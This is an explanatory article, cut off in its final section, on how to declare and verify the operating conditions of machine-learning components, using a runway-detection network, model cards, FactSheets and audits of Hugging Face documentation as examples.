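# Operating-envelope declarations for machine learning systems and how to verify them

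## What an operating envelope is and why learned systems make it hard to state

An operating envelope is the set of conditions under which a system's maker promises that it will perform as stated. For an electronic part, the conditions are mostly voltages, currents and temperatures; for an aircraft, they are combinations of speed, altitude, weight and balance. An operating-envelope declaration states the conditions, the performance promised inside them, the evidence for that promise, and what happens when the system leaves them. Engineers depend on these declarations because they can seldom examine the inside of every component they buy. Machine learning systems, which learn their behaviour from examples instead of following written rules, now interpret camera images for cars, aircraft and surgical robots. It is much less clear what a declaration for one of these systems would look like.

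### Datasheets and flight envelopes

All four parts appear in Texas Instruments' datasheet for the LMR33630, a chip that converts a higher voltage to a lower one. The conditions are an input between 3.8 and 36 volts, a load of up to 3 amperes and a temperature inside the chip between −40 and 125 °C. The promised performance is given as minimum and maximum values. For example, the feedback voltage, which the chip uses to regulate its output, stays between 0.985 and 1.015 volts. The evidence is a brief statement that the limits rest on "test, design or statistical correlation". Outside the stated conditions, the chip shuts down when it overheats, stays off when the input voltage is too low, and limits the current when the load draws too much.

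A separate table gives absolute maximum ratings, including 38 volts and 150 °C, beyond which the chip may suffer permanent damage. Between 36 and 38 volts the chip should survive, but Texas Instruments does not guarantee how well it will work. According to the trade magazine Electronics Cooling, makers generally guarantee electrical performance only within the recommended conditions, and they usually leave a margin, so a part often works somewhat beyond its stated range. Some companies test parts for use outside that range, a practice called uprating, and the Boeing 777's avionics contain many uprated parts.

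Chip makers don't measure every chip at every temperature. Texas Instruments tests all LMR33630 parts at 25 °C and verifies the limits at other temperatures by statistical correlation, according to a note in one version of the datasheet that a customer asks about in the support forum thread *LMR33630 method of defining electrical characteristics*. This is defensible because, as Electronics Cooling explains, semiconductor physics determines how electrical properties drift with temperature, so the maker's tests only have to establish the limits. Knowing the physics also helps explain changes in a part's behavior. After Texas Instruments moved another part to a different factory, it had to raise the maximum supply current from 30 to 36 milliamperes, and it attributed the increase to a reference diode with a higher breakdown voltage.

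Aviation law allows this kind of inference. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, by Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, gives a simple example of a flight envelope, the set of allowed combinations of altitude and Mach number (airspeed relative to the speed of sound). Aircraft also have weight and balance limits. *§ 25.21 Proof of compliance*, in the online US federal regulations (eCFR), requires a manufacturer to meet each flight requirement at every appropriate combination of weight and centre of gravity for which it seeks certification. The manufacturer may show this by flight tests, or by calculations that are based on tests and equally accurate. It has to investigate each probable combination only where it cannot reasonably infer compliance from the combinations already investigated.

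Two further rules limit the inference. Under eCFR's *§ 25.27 Center of gravity limits*, no center of gravity limit may lie beyond the extremes within which the manufacturer has proven the structure and shown compliance in flight. Structural analysis is acceptable only for kinds of structure on which experience has shown the method to be reliable, a principle that *AC 25.307-1*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, traces back to the early 1940s.

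An engineer can therefore vouch for a point that no one has tested. The conditions are a few measurable quantities, and known equations describe how stress, lift or current varies with them, so engineers can use a test at a heavy load to learn about lighter ones. Every point also has an explicit requirement, so anyone with a voltmeter can tell whether a reading of 1.02 volts is acceptable.

### Behaviour inferred from examples

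Both supports are missing for a network that looks for a runway in a camera image, the running example from here on. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere et al., 2023) explains why the aviation industry wants such a network. Airliners can already land automatically, but the equipment is expensive to install and maintain and reduces the number of landings an airport can handle per hour, so crews use it only in bad weather. In good visibility, a pilot still has to see the runway at a specified distance. If airliners one day fly with a single pilot, a camera system could take over part of that work. Its first stage, the runway detector, draws a box around the runway in the image. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme et al., 2026) describes later stages that locate the runway's corners inside the box and use them to compute the aircraft's position.

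No one knows how to write "find the runway" as a rule about pixels that works everywhere. Earlier programs searched for edges, templates and textures that experts had chosen, and Ducoffe and colleagues report that they coped poorly with objects near the runway and generalised badly. Developers of a learned detector don't have to write such a rule. They show a network thousands of images with the runway's position marked, and an algorithm adjusts the network's numerical weights until its boxes match the marks. Kaakai and colleagues write that the intended behaviour "is inferred from a body of data" rather than specified and programmed. The weights contain no equation that links the error at one aircraft position to the error at another, which is the kind of equation the engineer of the voltage converter relied on.

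Developers rely on a statistical assumption instead of physics. They assume that the training examples and the inputs in use come from the same probability distribution, called the training distribution. They then set aside test data, which are further examples not used in training. If f(x) is the network's answer to an image x and Ω(x) is the correct answer, developers want to know the probability that f(x) ≠ Ω(x) when x comes from the training distribution. They estimate it by the share of test images on which the network errs.

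The estimate is legitimate, but it does not guarantee performance at every point of the range, as a datasheet limit does. A test score is an average over a distribution, so a network can reach 95% while failing every time on one particular approach to one airport. The average also depends on how often each situation occurs, which a list of limits does not specify. The image generator of Ducoffe and colleagues places aircraft around the middle of each permitted range by adding random noise to the central values, whereas Bougacha and colleagues draw positions evenly across theirs. Even with identical limits, the two methods would produce different distributions, and the same detector could score differently on them.

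Even a perfect estimate stops being valid when inputs in use no longer follow the training distribution. Researchers call this distribution shift and distinguish two main kinds. In a covariate shift, the appearance of the data changes but its meaning stays the same, as when haze, a low sun or a different camera alters the picture of an ordinary runway. In a semantic shift, the content changes, as when the scene contains a new kind of object, or familiar objects in an unusual arrangement, such as a crane parked across the runway threshold. After a semantic shift, the model can have no correct answer available. For example, a classifier that can only output "cat" or "dog" will mislabel a frog.

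Covariate shift can be severe even when every stated condition stays the same. Bougacha and colleagues described landing scenarios in a common file format and rendered them with five image sources: three virtual globes built on satellite imagery and two flight simulators. The permitted aircraft positions and the clear weather were the same for all five. A detector trained only on images from the simulator X-Plane did well on other X-Plane images but poorly on the other four sources, probably because it had overfitted to X-Plane's runway models and textures. A detector trained on all five sources had the best average result. An operating-envelope declaration could easily miss this kind of shift, because someone listing the conditions of a landing would be unlikely to include the rendering software.

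### Three sets of inputs

Three sets of inputs are easy to confuse at this point.

- The inputs inside the declared conditions. In driving and aviation the usual term for these conditions is the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which a system or learned component is designed to function. For the runway detector they are limits on the aircraft's position and attitude, the so-called landing cone, plus a clearly marked, fully visible runway in clear daylight.
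- The inputs that resemble the training data, in the sense that they could have come from the training distribution. Anything else is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input.
- The inputs that the model gets right. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, call this set the model scope and define it as all x for which f(x) = Ω(x).

People fix the declared conditions by writing them down, and an aircraft can often check them in flight with satellite positioning and inertial sensors. The training data determine the second set, which has no sharp edge. Guérin and colleagues point out that only the training examples themselves certainly belong to it. With data as complex as images, even ordinary test pictures lie outside the region that the training examples span, so a model always has to extrapolate to some degree. Model scope has an exact boundary,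 but nobody can draw it without knowing the correct answer for every possible input. The boundary is also specific to one network, and retraining moves it. The converter avoids these problems because its thermal shutdown measures temperature, the same quantity that the datasheet limits.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, show all three sets in one diagram for the runway detector. They draw the training-like inputs and the model scope inside the declared conditions, reasoning that developers should collect data to match those conditions and that inputs from outside them should never reach the model. They acknowledge that this arrangement is a choice. It makes sense as a design goal, but it describes real data poorly, and much of the evidence for that comes from their own experiment.

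First, the declared conditions can differ from the training data. Dario and colleagues checked 12,212 training images from the LARD dataset against the landing cone and found that only 7,868 of them, about 64%, lay inside. They removed the rest before training. Otherwise, the network's training data would have included conditions that the declaration excludes. The opposite mismatch occurs in the X-Plane case, where an image from another source shows a permitted approach in permitted weather but is unlike the images the detector was trained on.

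A network can also misclassify familiar inputs and correctly classify unfamiliar ones. Guérin and colleagues studied a network that performed well on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. It still misclassified 127 of the 50,000 training images, although no input can resemble the training data more closely than a training image does. When they brightened the test images step by step, accuracy fell from about 94% to 80%, then to 55% and 38%. At the last step the network still recognised some of the pictures, including a cat that they give as an example of an unfamiliar input handled correctly. It is hard to say at which step the images left the training distribution, and someone would have to choose any threshold.

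*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) finds a related confusion in the tools meant to recognise unfamiliar inputs. One popular family of methods treats a model's uncertainty as a sign that an input is unfamiliar, and another uses distance in the model's internal representation as the sign. But a model can be uncertain about an ordinary image, and the paper argues that the resulting errors are irreducible.

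For a user, the most important mismatch is between the declared conditions and what the model gets right. Dario and colleagues tested a small, briefly tuned detector under strict criteria. A box had to overlap the true one by at least 70% (the shared area divided by the combined area), and one missed or spurious box made the whole image count as an error. The detector erred on about 20% of 2,212 synthetic runway images it had never seen. That is too many errors for use on an airliner, but enough to show where they occur. Images inside the declared landing cone that the detector got wrong made up 15.6% of the test set, and images outside the cone that it got right made up 15.9%. Those figures imply an error rate of roughly 20% inside the cone and 22% outside. The difference is very small, though many of the outside images may have been close to the boundary.

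Bougacha and colleagues saw something similar with a stronger detector. They trained it only on runways within their limits and tested it on runways where some parameter exceeded its normal range but stayed within twice the limit. It found 4,632 of these 8,178 runways.

The corrupted images in the experiment by Dario and colleagues show the sharpest contrast. They added artificial fog to the test images at three strengths. This put the images outside the declared conditions, which require clear weather, but the share of images with errors rose only from 20% to between 24% and 29%. They also added random pixel noise, of the kind a faulty camera might produce. The declared conditions do not cover camera faults, so these images still technically met them, and their recorded positions and attitudes had not changed. The error rate rose to 32% at the weakest noise setting, 60% at the next and 82%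 at the strongest.

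## Writing the conditions down

The conditions declared for the runway detector ruled out fog, which raised its error rate only modestly, but did not mention camera noise, which made it fail on most images at the stronger settings. The practice of declaring operating conditions comes from driving automation, where developers had to state which roads, weather and traffic a self-driving car could handle. Aviation engineers have since adapted it to learned components.

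### From roads to aircraft

SAE International's driving automation standard, J3016, defines the operational design domain (ODD) as the conditions under which a driving automation system, or a single feature of one, is designed to operate. These include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and road or traffic features that must be present or absent. For example, a motorway driving feature might require lane markings and a barrier between opposing directions of traffic.

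ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, provides a format for writing the conditions down. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) adapts it for aircraft. The format sorts the attributes of the surroundings into three branches. Scenery covers whatever stays in place, such as roads or runways. Environmental elements are mainly weather and atmosphere, but also include attributes such as the connection to outside infrastructure. Dynamic elements are the other participants and the vehicle itself. The engineer fills in a table in which each row gives an attribute, its value or range, and a qualifier, "include" or "exclude". The operator must not use the system in an excluded condition, or has to switch it off.

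Marking a value "include" means the system has to work at that value in every combination with the other included values. Ten included attributes with five values each make nearly ten million combinations, too many to test one by one.

Anyone who uses the format also assumes that attributes missing from the table have no effect on the system. Werner and colleagues add that developers must validate this assumption. In the runway experiment, the assumption was false for camera noise.

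A listed attribute can still be too vague to use. *Specifying Operational Design Domain in Autonomous Driving for Comprehensive Data Evaluation* (Barzamini et al., 2025) argues that driving ODDs are often too ambiguous for developers to check whether a dataset contains the conditions they describe. It presents a tool that uses AI models to break attributes such as "lane markings" into more specific variants and then look for them in the images. The tool classified lane-marking variants with up to 96.8% accuracy and kinds of road user with up to 97.8%. This is useful for auditing a large dataset, but the tool is also a learned system and makes errors.

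EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, asks for two lists of operating conditions in its non-binding 2024 *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. The operational domain describes the conditions for the whole system. The operational design domain (ODD) describes them in more detail for the learned component, meaning the model together with the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. What car engineers call the ODD corresponds to EASA's operational domain. EASA (2026) has since put a successor to the concept paper out for comment.

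EASA gives two reasons for the split. Aviation engineers already record the operating conditions of their products, but less formally than a learned system requires. A description of the whole system also lacks the detail developers need to select training data. A pilot can work with "good visibility", but the person collecting images also needs to know the required brightness and contrast, and how much blur the camera's vibration may cause. EASA suggests adding such parameters at the component level. Developers should trace each component parameter back to a system parameter wherever one exists.

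For the component's list, Werner and colleagues add two columns to the ISO table. One names the sensor that supplies each value, so that developers can look for the errors that sensor is prone to. The other records how the values are distributed, because a range alone doesn't show this. Some rows will have no sensor. A camera doesn't report the weather, for example, and the model never receives "light rain" as an input, but if the declaration includes light rain, the training images have to include it too.

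### The shape of the region

A table of included ranges, read literally, covers every combination of values within those ranges, so it describes a box. Real operating conditions seldom have that shape. Kaakai and colleagues explain why with a flight-envelope example, which also shows how a component's region relates to the aircraft's.

They begin by listing parameters in three groups. Environmental parameters lie outside the aircraft, such as air temperature, wind or dust, as well as brightness and blur for a camera. Operational parameters belong to the aircraft, such as altitude, Mach number and pitch. System health parameters specify whether the component must keep working after something breaks, such as a sensor or flight control surface. The runway detector's conditions lack this third group, where a row for camera faults would have belonged.

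Each parameter gets a range and, where it matters, a distribution. Together the ranges define a box with one dimension per parameter, and the ODD usually covers only part of it. EASA likewise expects the permitted range of one parameter to depend on the value of another where necessary.

In the example, the whole aircraft's envelope is an irregular hexagon on a chart of Mach number against altitude. The envelope for a learned component that works only during takeoff is the bottom of this hexagon, from Mach 0 to 0.4 and from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. This region is a rectangle with one corner cut off, because an aircraft at Mach 0 and 15,000 feet would be standing on a runway at that altitude, and no airport is that high.

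The model inside the component has an even smaller region. The developers in the example have too little takeoff data from below sea level, so they restrict the model to altitudes of 0 feet and above. A takeoff at Mach 0.4 and −1,300 feet is then an extreme but valid case for the component that lies outside the model's region, so the component needs another way to handle it.

Experience in service can widen the boundary. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed the Mach 0.4 limit during takeoff. Either the manufacturer meant to exclude these aircraft, or it overlooked a requirement and the limit should be Mach 0.5. The example therefore has four nested regions: those of the model, the component as specified, the component as operated, and the aircraft.

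The model's region does not have to fit inside the system's. Kaakai and colleagues allow it to be larger, which makes the model more robust near the edges, and EASA permits this in exceptional cases. More often the model's region is smaller. EASA lets developers limit the ODD to the area where the model performs as required, and stop refining the ODD once the model does so. This is sensible if another part of the aircraft takes over in the remaining area. Otherwise, a developer could improve the model's record by narrowing the conditions.

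A point can fall inside a carefully drawn region and still not belong there. Kaakai and colleagues describe two kinds of such points, one of which is the inlier, a point that gets in through a data error. For example, if a scaling mistake turns 20,000 feet into 2,000, the model receives an ordinary-looking takeoff altitude and responds with a control value suited to the wrong height. A second, independent altitude source could expose the mistake.

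The other kind, which they call a novelty, is harder to deal with because it satisfies every listed condition and falls outside the envelope only on a parameter that nobody listed. Their two-parameter envelope leaves out air temperature. Sound travels faster in warm air, so an aircraft flying at the same true airspeed has a lower Mach number on a hot day. In the example, a takeoff that should register as Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet gets the response meant for Mach 0.225. These numbers exaggerate the effect, since the air would have to be about 200 °C warmer for temperature alone to cause such a drop. Kaakai and colleagues conclude that monitoring in operation may be unable to catch novelties. If engineers knew which feature to check, they would already have made it a parameter. An implausible model output sometimes reveals the problem, but protection mostly has to come from a thorough search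 for parameters during development.

### The landing cone

The runway detector shows what a complete list looks like for a vision system. Arranged in the ISO format, the conditions that Dario and colleagues set for it are these:

| Branch | Attribute | Qualifier | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Runway markings | Include | Distinctive (threshold stripes, centreline) |
| Scenery | Anything hiding part of the runway | Exclude | Any |
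| Environment | Light | Include | Clear daylight |
| Environment | Adverse weather | Exclude | Fog, rain and similar |
| Dynamic | Distance along the approach | Include | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Dynamic | Vertical path angle | Include | −3.8° to −2.2° |
| Dynamic | Lateral path angle | Include | −4° to 4° |
| Dynamic | Roll | Include | −10° to 10° |
| Dynamic | Pitch | Include | −8° to 0° |
| Dynamic | Yaw | Include | −10° to 10° |
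| Dynamic | Runways whose landing cone contains the aircraft | Include | Exactly one |

The six numerical ranges make up the landing cone, which is a box when written as angles and a distance but a cone when measured in metres. Three nautical miles out, the aircraft is allowed to be roughly 400 metres to either side of the centreline, and at one nautical mile roughly a third of that. Because the engineers chose angles, they did not need a separate rule for how the permitted offset shrinks with distance. The last row excludes positions from which the aircraft could be approaching either of two runways, which can happen where parallel runways are close together.

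The words in the other rows are harder to apply. Anyone with the aircraft's position can check whether it is within 3 nautical miles, but people may disagree about when a worn centreline stops being distinctive. Dario and colleagues based the list partly on the system's intended function and partly on what the LARD image generator could produce, so not all of the conditions come from what an airline would want.

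Dario and colleagues audited the LARD training images against only the six numerical ranges and rejected more than a third of them. The dataset records the airport, the runway, the aircraft's position and attitude, and an estimated time of day, but not weather or lighting, so they could not check those rows image by image. This may matter little for synthetic images from a generator with few weather options, but it would leave a large part of the declaration unchecked for footage from real flights.

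Dario and colleagues also describe a method, developed by Cappi and colleagues, for translating such conditions into limits on the image itself. It uses camera geometry to work out, from the aircraft's permitted positions, where the runway can appear in the image and what shape it can have. Developers can then check an image directly against at least the geometric conditions.

### Deriving the region from recordings

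Some dependencies between parameters are too complicated for experts to write down, especially those involving weather. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) propose computing the operating region from recorded operating data instead.

Their method starts with records that someone has labelled as inside or outside the intended conditions. It sets some of the inside records apart for later and merges near-identical ones among the rest, so that a thousand visits to the same state count once. Each remaining record becomes an anchor point, surrounded by a score that is 1 at the anchor and falls off smoothly with distance. For a condition x with n parameters, the score from anchor i is

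αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ Σₖ ((xₖ − xᵢₖ) / wᵢₖ)²),

where the sum runs over the n parameters and wᵢₖ is the width of the score along parameter k. One width away from the anchor along one parameter, the score is about 0.61. The method then combines the scores of all N anchors:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)).

A point that scores 0.61 from each of two anchors gets about 0.85 overall, so neighbouring records reinforce each other, but the total never exceeds 1.

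The method also sets the widths from the data. It measures the distance from each anchor to its nearest neighbour and takes the median. Anchors in crowded areas get widths of up to √(ln N) times this median, enough to bridge the gaps between them, while isolated anchors get much narrower ones. Next, if any record labelled as outside scores too high, the method shrinks the anchor score that contributes most, and repeats this until all outside records score below a chosen limit. Finally, it uses the records it had set aside to choose a threshold for membership. With a budget of 10%, for example, it picks the threshold so that a future inside record has at most a 10% chance of falling below it.

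Christensen and colleagues first tested the method on artificial regions whose true shape they knew. They compared it with the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the anchors. On a banana-shaped region, their method's overlap with the truth, measured as for the runway boxes, was 0.775. The hull's was 0.338 because it fills in the hollow side. On a ring, their method scored 0.892 and the hull 0.898, but the hull's errors lay deep inside the hole, while their method's lay close to the edge.

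The next test used an aircraft collision-avoidance system, for which the correct region was also known. For the vertical component, the test used 622,110 recorded states as anchors and checked a million other points. More than 99% of the points that the method accepted were truly inside the region, compared with 79% for a rule that accepts everything. But at the threshold for a 10% budget, the method accepted only 59% of the test points that were truly inside, and only 46% for the horizontal component. The recordings did not cover large parts of the permitted region. The 10% budget therefore holds for new flights that resemble the recorded ones, but not necessarily for the rest of what the system was designed for.

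This caution is useful in a safety argument because the region expands only where there is data. But the method depends heavily on the quality of the recordings. Christensen and colleagues point out that it finds where data is dense, which is different from where operation is safe. If crews regularly flew in a dangerous condition and nobody labelled it as outside the region, the region will include it. They have not tested what happens when labels are wrong or when operation drifts away from the recordings. With sparse data in five dimensions, the result also depended strongly on the width setting. At a fixed threshold, the overlap with the true region was at most 0.029 with the standard setting and up to 0.591 with a narrower one.

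The method also takes the list of parameters as given. It can find a complicated boundary in altitude and speed, but if nobody recorded the temperature, it will still treat Kaakai and colleagues' hot-day takeoff as normal. Christensen and colleagues present their region as one piece of evidence alongside expert judgement, which seems right.

### Doubts about written conditions

Dario and colleagues mention that developers usually choose machine learning because they cannot specify the domain fully. This difficulty affects every approach so far, and it may seem odd to demand a full specification of the conditions from these developers.

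The two specifications concern different things, however. Nobody can define a runway in terms of pixels, but engineers can still require the aircraft to be within 3 nautical miles of one. Dario and colleagues themselves note that engineers can set limits on system variables such as position, speed and weather. This answers the objection for the landing cone, but less well for "distinctive markings", where describing the condition is nearly as hard as the detector's own task. EASA accepts that some parameters must be described by meaning instead of by number, and it asks experts on both the system and the learned component to check that the list is correct and complete.

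A review cannot guarantee that a list of operating conditions is complete. Werner and colleagues call a list complete only if it includes every safety-relevant attribute, and a novel attribute is by definition one the reviewers missed. Kaakai and colleagues expect developers to find some of these gaps in testing and others only in service, and then to add parameters or change ranges. A declaration for a learned component therefore has to allow for revision.

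In a short 2024 position paper, *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid object to describing operating conditions in human terms. People list fog and rain because these make it hard for people to see, but a network processes arrays of numbers, and quite different things may cause it to fail. Their examples include a piece of street art that an object detector labelled as a bus, and the fatal 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated car kept changing its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. They argue that refining the human list of conditions, or collecting more data to match it, closes a few gaps at best and may create false confidence.

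Their two cases show networks making mistakes that a person would not, but a better list might have prevented those mistakes. The runway experiment is stronger evidence, because Dario and colleagues tested the same detector under both kinds of condition, and pixel noise harmed its performance far more than fog did.

Part of the solution is to keep the human terms and add others. Pilots need conditions they can recognise and act on, such as "no fog". The component's own ODD can also include brightness, blur and sensor faults, as EASA and Kaakai and colleagues propose. A limit on pixel noise would have covered the worst case in the runway experiment. But someone first has to suspect that noise matters, and some of a network's weak spots may not match anything engineers have a name for.

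Ryan and McDermid therefore want developers to use the human list to design the model, then probe the trained model to find out where it actually works. Any gaps between the two would feed into the safety analysis, and developers would retrain only if a gap was dangerous and they had no better way to deal with it. Ryan and McDermid are unsure how feasible this is. Someone would have to translate the network's internal representation into terms that a safety engineer can use, and each retraining could move the boundaries again. A large shift could force changes to the rest of the system's safety design, so they want developers to limit how far any update moves the boundaries.

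## Model cards and other documents shipped with a model

Developers who download a trained model usually get a model card, a short document that describes what the model is for and how it performed in tests. They seldom receive anything like the table for the landing cone. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* and pointed to the electronics industry's datasheets as an example. Laboratories that release large general-purpose models publish much longer versions called system cards.

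### The fields of a model card

The template has nine sections, and several of them supply parts of an operating-envelope declaration:

| Section | What the developer writes | Part of a declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence, contact | None, but it identifies the model |
| Intended use | Main uses and users, out-of-scope uses | Conditions |
| Factors | People, instruments and surroundings that may change performance, and which of these the tests covered | Conditions |
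| Metrics | Performance measures, decision thresholds, method of estimating uncertainty | Evidence |
| Evaluation data | Test datasets, reasons for choosing them, preprocessing | Evidence |
| Training data | The same details if possible, otherwise at least the distribution over groups | Evidence |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors | Measured performance |
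| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, steps taken against them | Conditions, if it names uses to avoid |
| Caveats and recommendations | Groups missing from the tests, further tests needed, advice | Gaps in the evidence |

The description of an out-of-scope use can be as precise as a datasheet limit. Mitchell and colleagues give the example "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens", where a token is a word or part of a word. Software can check this limit by counting the tokens before it calls the model.

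Factors are usually harder to check. The developer lists every factor likely to affect performance, then those the tests covered, and explains any difference between the two lists. A carefully written card therefore shows which relevant factors were not tested. The prompt about instruments might also have led the runway detector's developers to list camera noise.

Results broken down by factor can expose failures that an average hides. Mitchell and colleagues include a sample card for a network that detects smiles in photographs. Its "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups.

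Model cards lack two parts of a full declaration. They report a model's scores on particular test sets, whereas the voltage converter's datasheet guarantees limits. They also have no field for what the software does outside its stated conditions, such as rejecting the input, warning the user or answering as usual. *Policy Cards* (2025) criticises model cards and similar documents on these grounds, calling them "largely descriptive". Organisations still lack a standard, machine-readable way to specify conditions of use and when to call in a person.

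A card also describes only one version of a model. The other sample card covers a classifier of toxic comments. The classifier's first version performed poorly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while the fifth performed much more evenly across the groups such words describe. Someone relying on an old card could overestimate or underestimate the current model's limits.

### Datasheets for datasets and FactSheets

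*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) applied the electronics analogy to data. Its questions cover a dataset from the reasons for creating it to its maintenance, including whether the data is a sample from a larger set and how the creators checked that it is representative. The answers help a reader judge which inputs resemble the training data. A table of permitted ranges does not show this. But Gebru and colleagues state that a datasheet is not meant as proof of what a dataset contains. They also want people to write it by hand, because one of its purposes is to make the creators think.

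IBM's FactSheets come closest to a full declaration. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) bases them on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer gives written assurance that its product meets a standard, usually on the strength of its own tests. A FactSheet describes a whole AI service, which may combine several models. The supplier answers questions about how well the service should perform on data with a different distribution, whether there are any performance guarantees, and how an outsider could verify the results. Other questions cover whether the service can detect differences between training data and data in use, and whether it alerts the user to them.

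A supplier can answer these questions and still promise very little, as a sample FactSheet for a fictitious fingerprint service shows. The service accepts images of 500 dots per inch from optical sensors. Its equal error rate on a public test set is 3.7%, so at one setting it wrongly accepts 3.7% of impostor attempts and wrongly rejects 3.7% of genuine ones. The supplier warns of "extremely poor performance" with other types of sensor. It answers "No" when asked whether the service checks for differences between training and usage data, leaves the question about guarantees unanswered, and describes its monitoring for drift as "Proprietary".

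### How developers fill in the cards

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, studied the 74,970 models on the public repository Hugging Face on 1 October 2022. Only 32,111 of them, about 43%, had a card, but these models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used keywords to work out which sections each card contained:

| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
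|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Most developers described how they had trained the model, but few described how well it worked or where it failed. The share of cards with a limitations section was also falling, by roughly 0.3 percentage points a week after allowing for the type of model.

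Even a completed section may not contain a usable limit. Liang and colleagues quote a warning that a model "may not generalize well for all use cases", which is true of almost any model. They also quote a warning that a summariser may ignore text after the first 1,024 tokens, which a user can check and work around. Evaluation sections tended to give one score for the whole test set, without the breakdown that Mitchell and colleagues wanted.

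Liang and colleagues also tested whether better cards attract users. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had no card or a very short one, spending about 40 minutes on each. The researchers compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, using 92 similar models as a control group. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the control group's downloads did not change significantly. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, about the same as the control group's 2.4%. The Thanksgiving holiday may have masked an effect in the first batch, but the evidence is weak with so few models. Download counts also don't measure whether people used the models more appropriately.

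Later audits disagree about how often cards state limits, partly because they sampled different models. For *Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025), four people read the cards of 500 sentiment classifiers, which label a text as positive, negative or neutral. They found that 99% of the cards listed no out-of-scope uses and 96% listed no limitations. The top 100 classifiers received over 99.99% of the downloads, so most of the others have hardly any users. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found out-of-scope uses on roughly 60% of a more varied set of 100 cards, but it counted superficial mentions too. Developers had put usage information under 97 different headings.

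The 2026 figures also vary with model popularity. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) found technical limitations for only 16.7% of about 98,000 Hugging Face models. A keyword check in *Learning From the Best* (2026) found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded general-purpose models with public weights. Nearly all had a card and 75% had safety-specific fields, but these fields often contained only a general disclaimer, such as "may generate harmful content", with no information on how this was tested or under what conditions it happened.

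Kadasi and colleagues also checked the reported scores. About 60% of the cards reported no scores, and almost none of the rest named the test data, so the researchers tested the models on standard datasets from similar domains. About 88% of the models did worse than their cards reported. The researchers conclude that the developers overstated performance, but distribution shift could produce the same result even if every developer had been honest.

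On 1,000 newly collected Reddit comments, the models' average F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.41, compared with 0.74 on their model cards. Some of this drop may be because the people who labelled the comments often disagreed. Without knowing the conditions behind the original scores, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from exaggeration.

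### Rewriting one limitation

The smile detector's card lists intended uses that include finding smiling photos and describing pictures to blind people. It also lists lighting as a factor that may affect performance, but making that limitation checkable would take tests on photos labeled for lighting. The card's tests cover only age and gender, and the test photos come from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity pictures that has no lighting labels. Someone with photos from a dim restaurant therefore can't tell from the card whether they are too dark for the detector.

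The rewritten version below uses illustrative numbers, which a developer would have to replace with measured ones.

| Part | Published card | Rewritten card |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Lighting is a potentially relevant factor | Light of at least 80 lux, estimated from the exposure settings in the photo file |
| Performance | Error rates between 4% and 14% on CelebA, at unknown light levels | At most 15% errors on smiling faces and at most 15% on unsmiling ones, in every group by age, gender and skin type |
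| Evidence | No lighting test | Photos of 400 people per group, smiling and unsmiling, at 80, 200 and 1,000 lux by light meter; the 95% confidence interval for each error rate must stay below 15% |
| Response on exit | None | The software gives no smile label, reports "too dark to judge" and logs the photo |

Eighty lux is roughly the light in a dim living room. Cameras usually store the shutter time, aperture and sensitivity with each photo, and software can use these to estimate how bright the scene was. If the settings are missing, the software should treat the photo as outside the declared conditions.

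Setting a limit on the brightness of the face in the image would be a mistake, though simpler, because the software could then reject people with dark skin in good light. Cameras also brighten dark scenes automatically, so an image full of noise can still look bright enough.

A group can fail the test even if its measured miss rate is below the 15% limit, because the upper end of the confidence interval must also be within the limit. If the detector misses 44 of 400 smiles in a group (11%), the upper end is about 14.5% and the group passes. With 52 misses (13%), the upper end is nearly 17% and the group fails.

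How the system responds to an input outside its operating envelope matters most for a blind user, who cannot see that a photo is dark and would otherwise hear that a friend isn't smiling.

The rewritten text adds only a few lines to the card, but somebody has to photograph hundreds of people to justify the limit, because the CelebA results contain no information about lighting. A limit on humidity, which the card also lists, would be harder to set because photo files do not normally record it. The developer would have to look for a visible effect, such as lost contrast from a fogged lens, and set a limit on that.

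### What Article 13 requires

The European Union's AI Act will require some of this information for high-risk systems. These include systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and systems in products that fall under the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as toys and lifts. Under Article 13, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) must give the deployer (the organisation that uses it) instructions for use.

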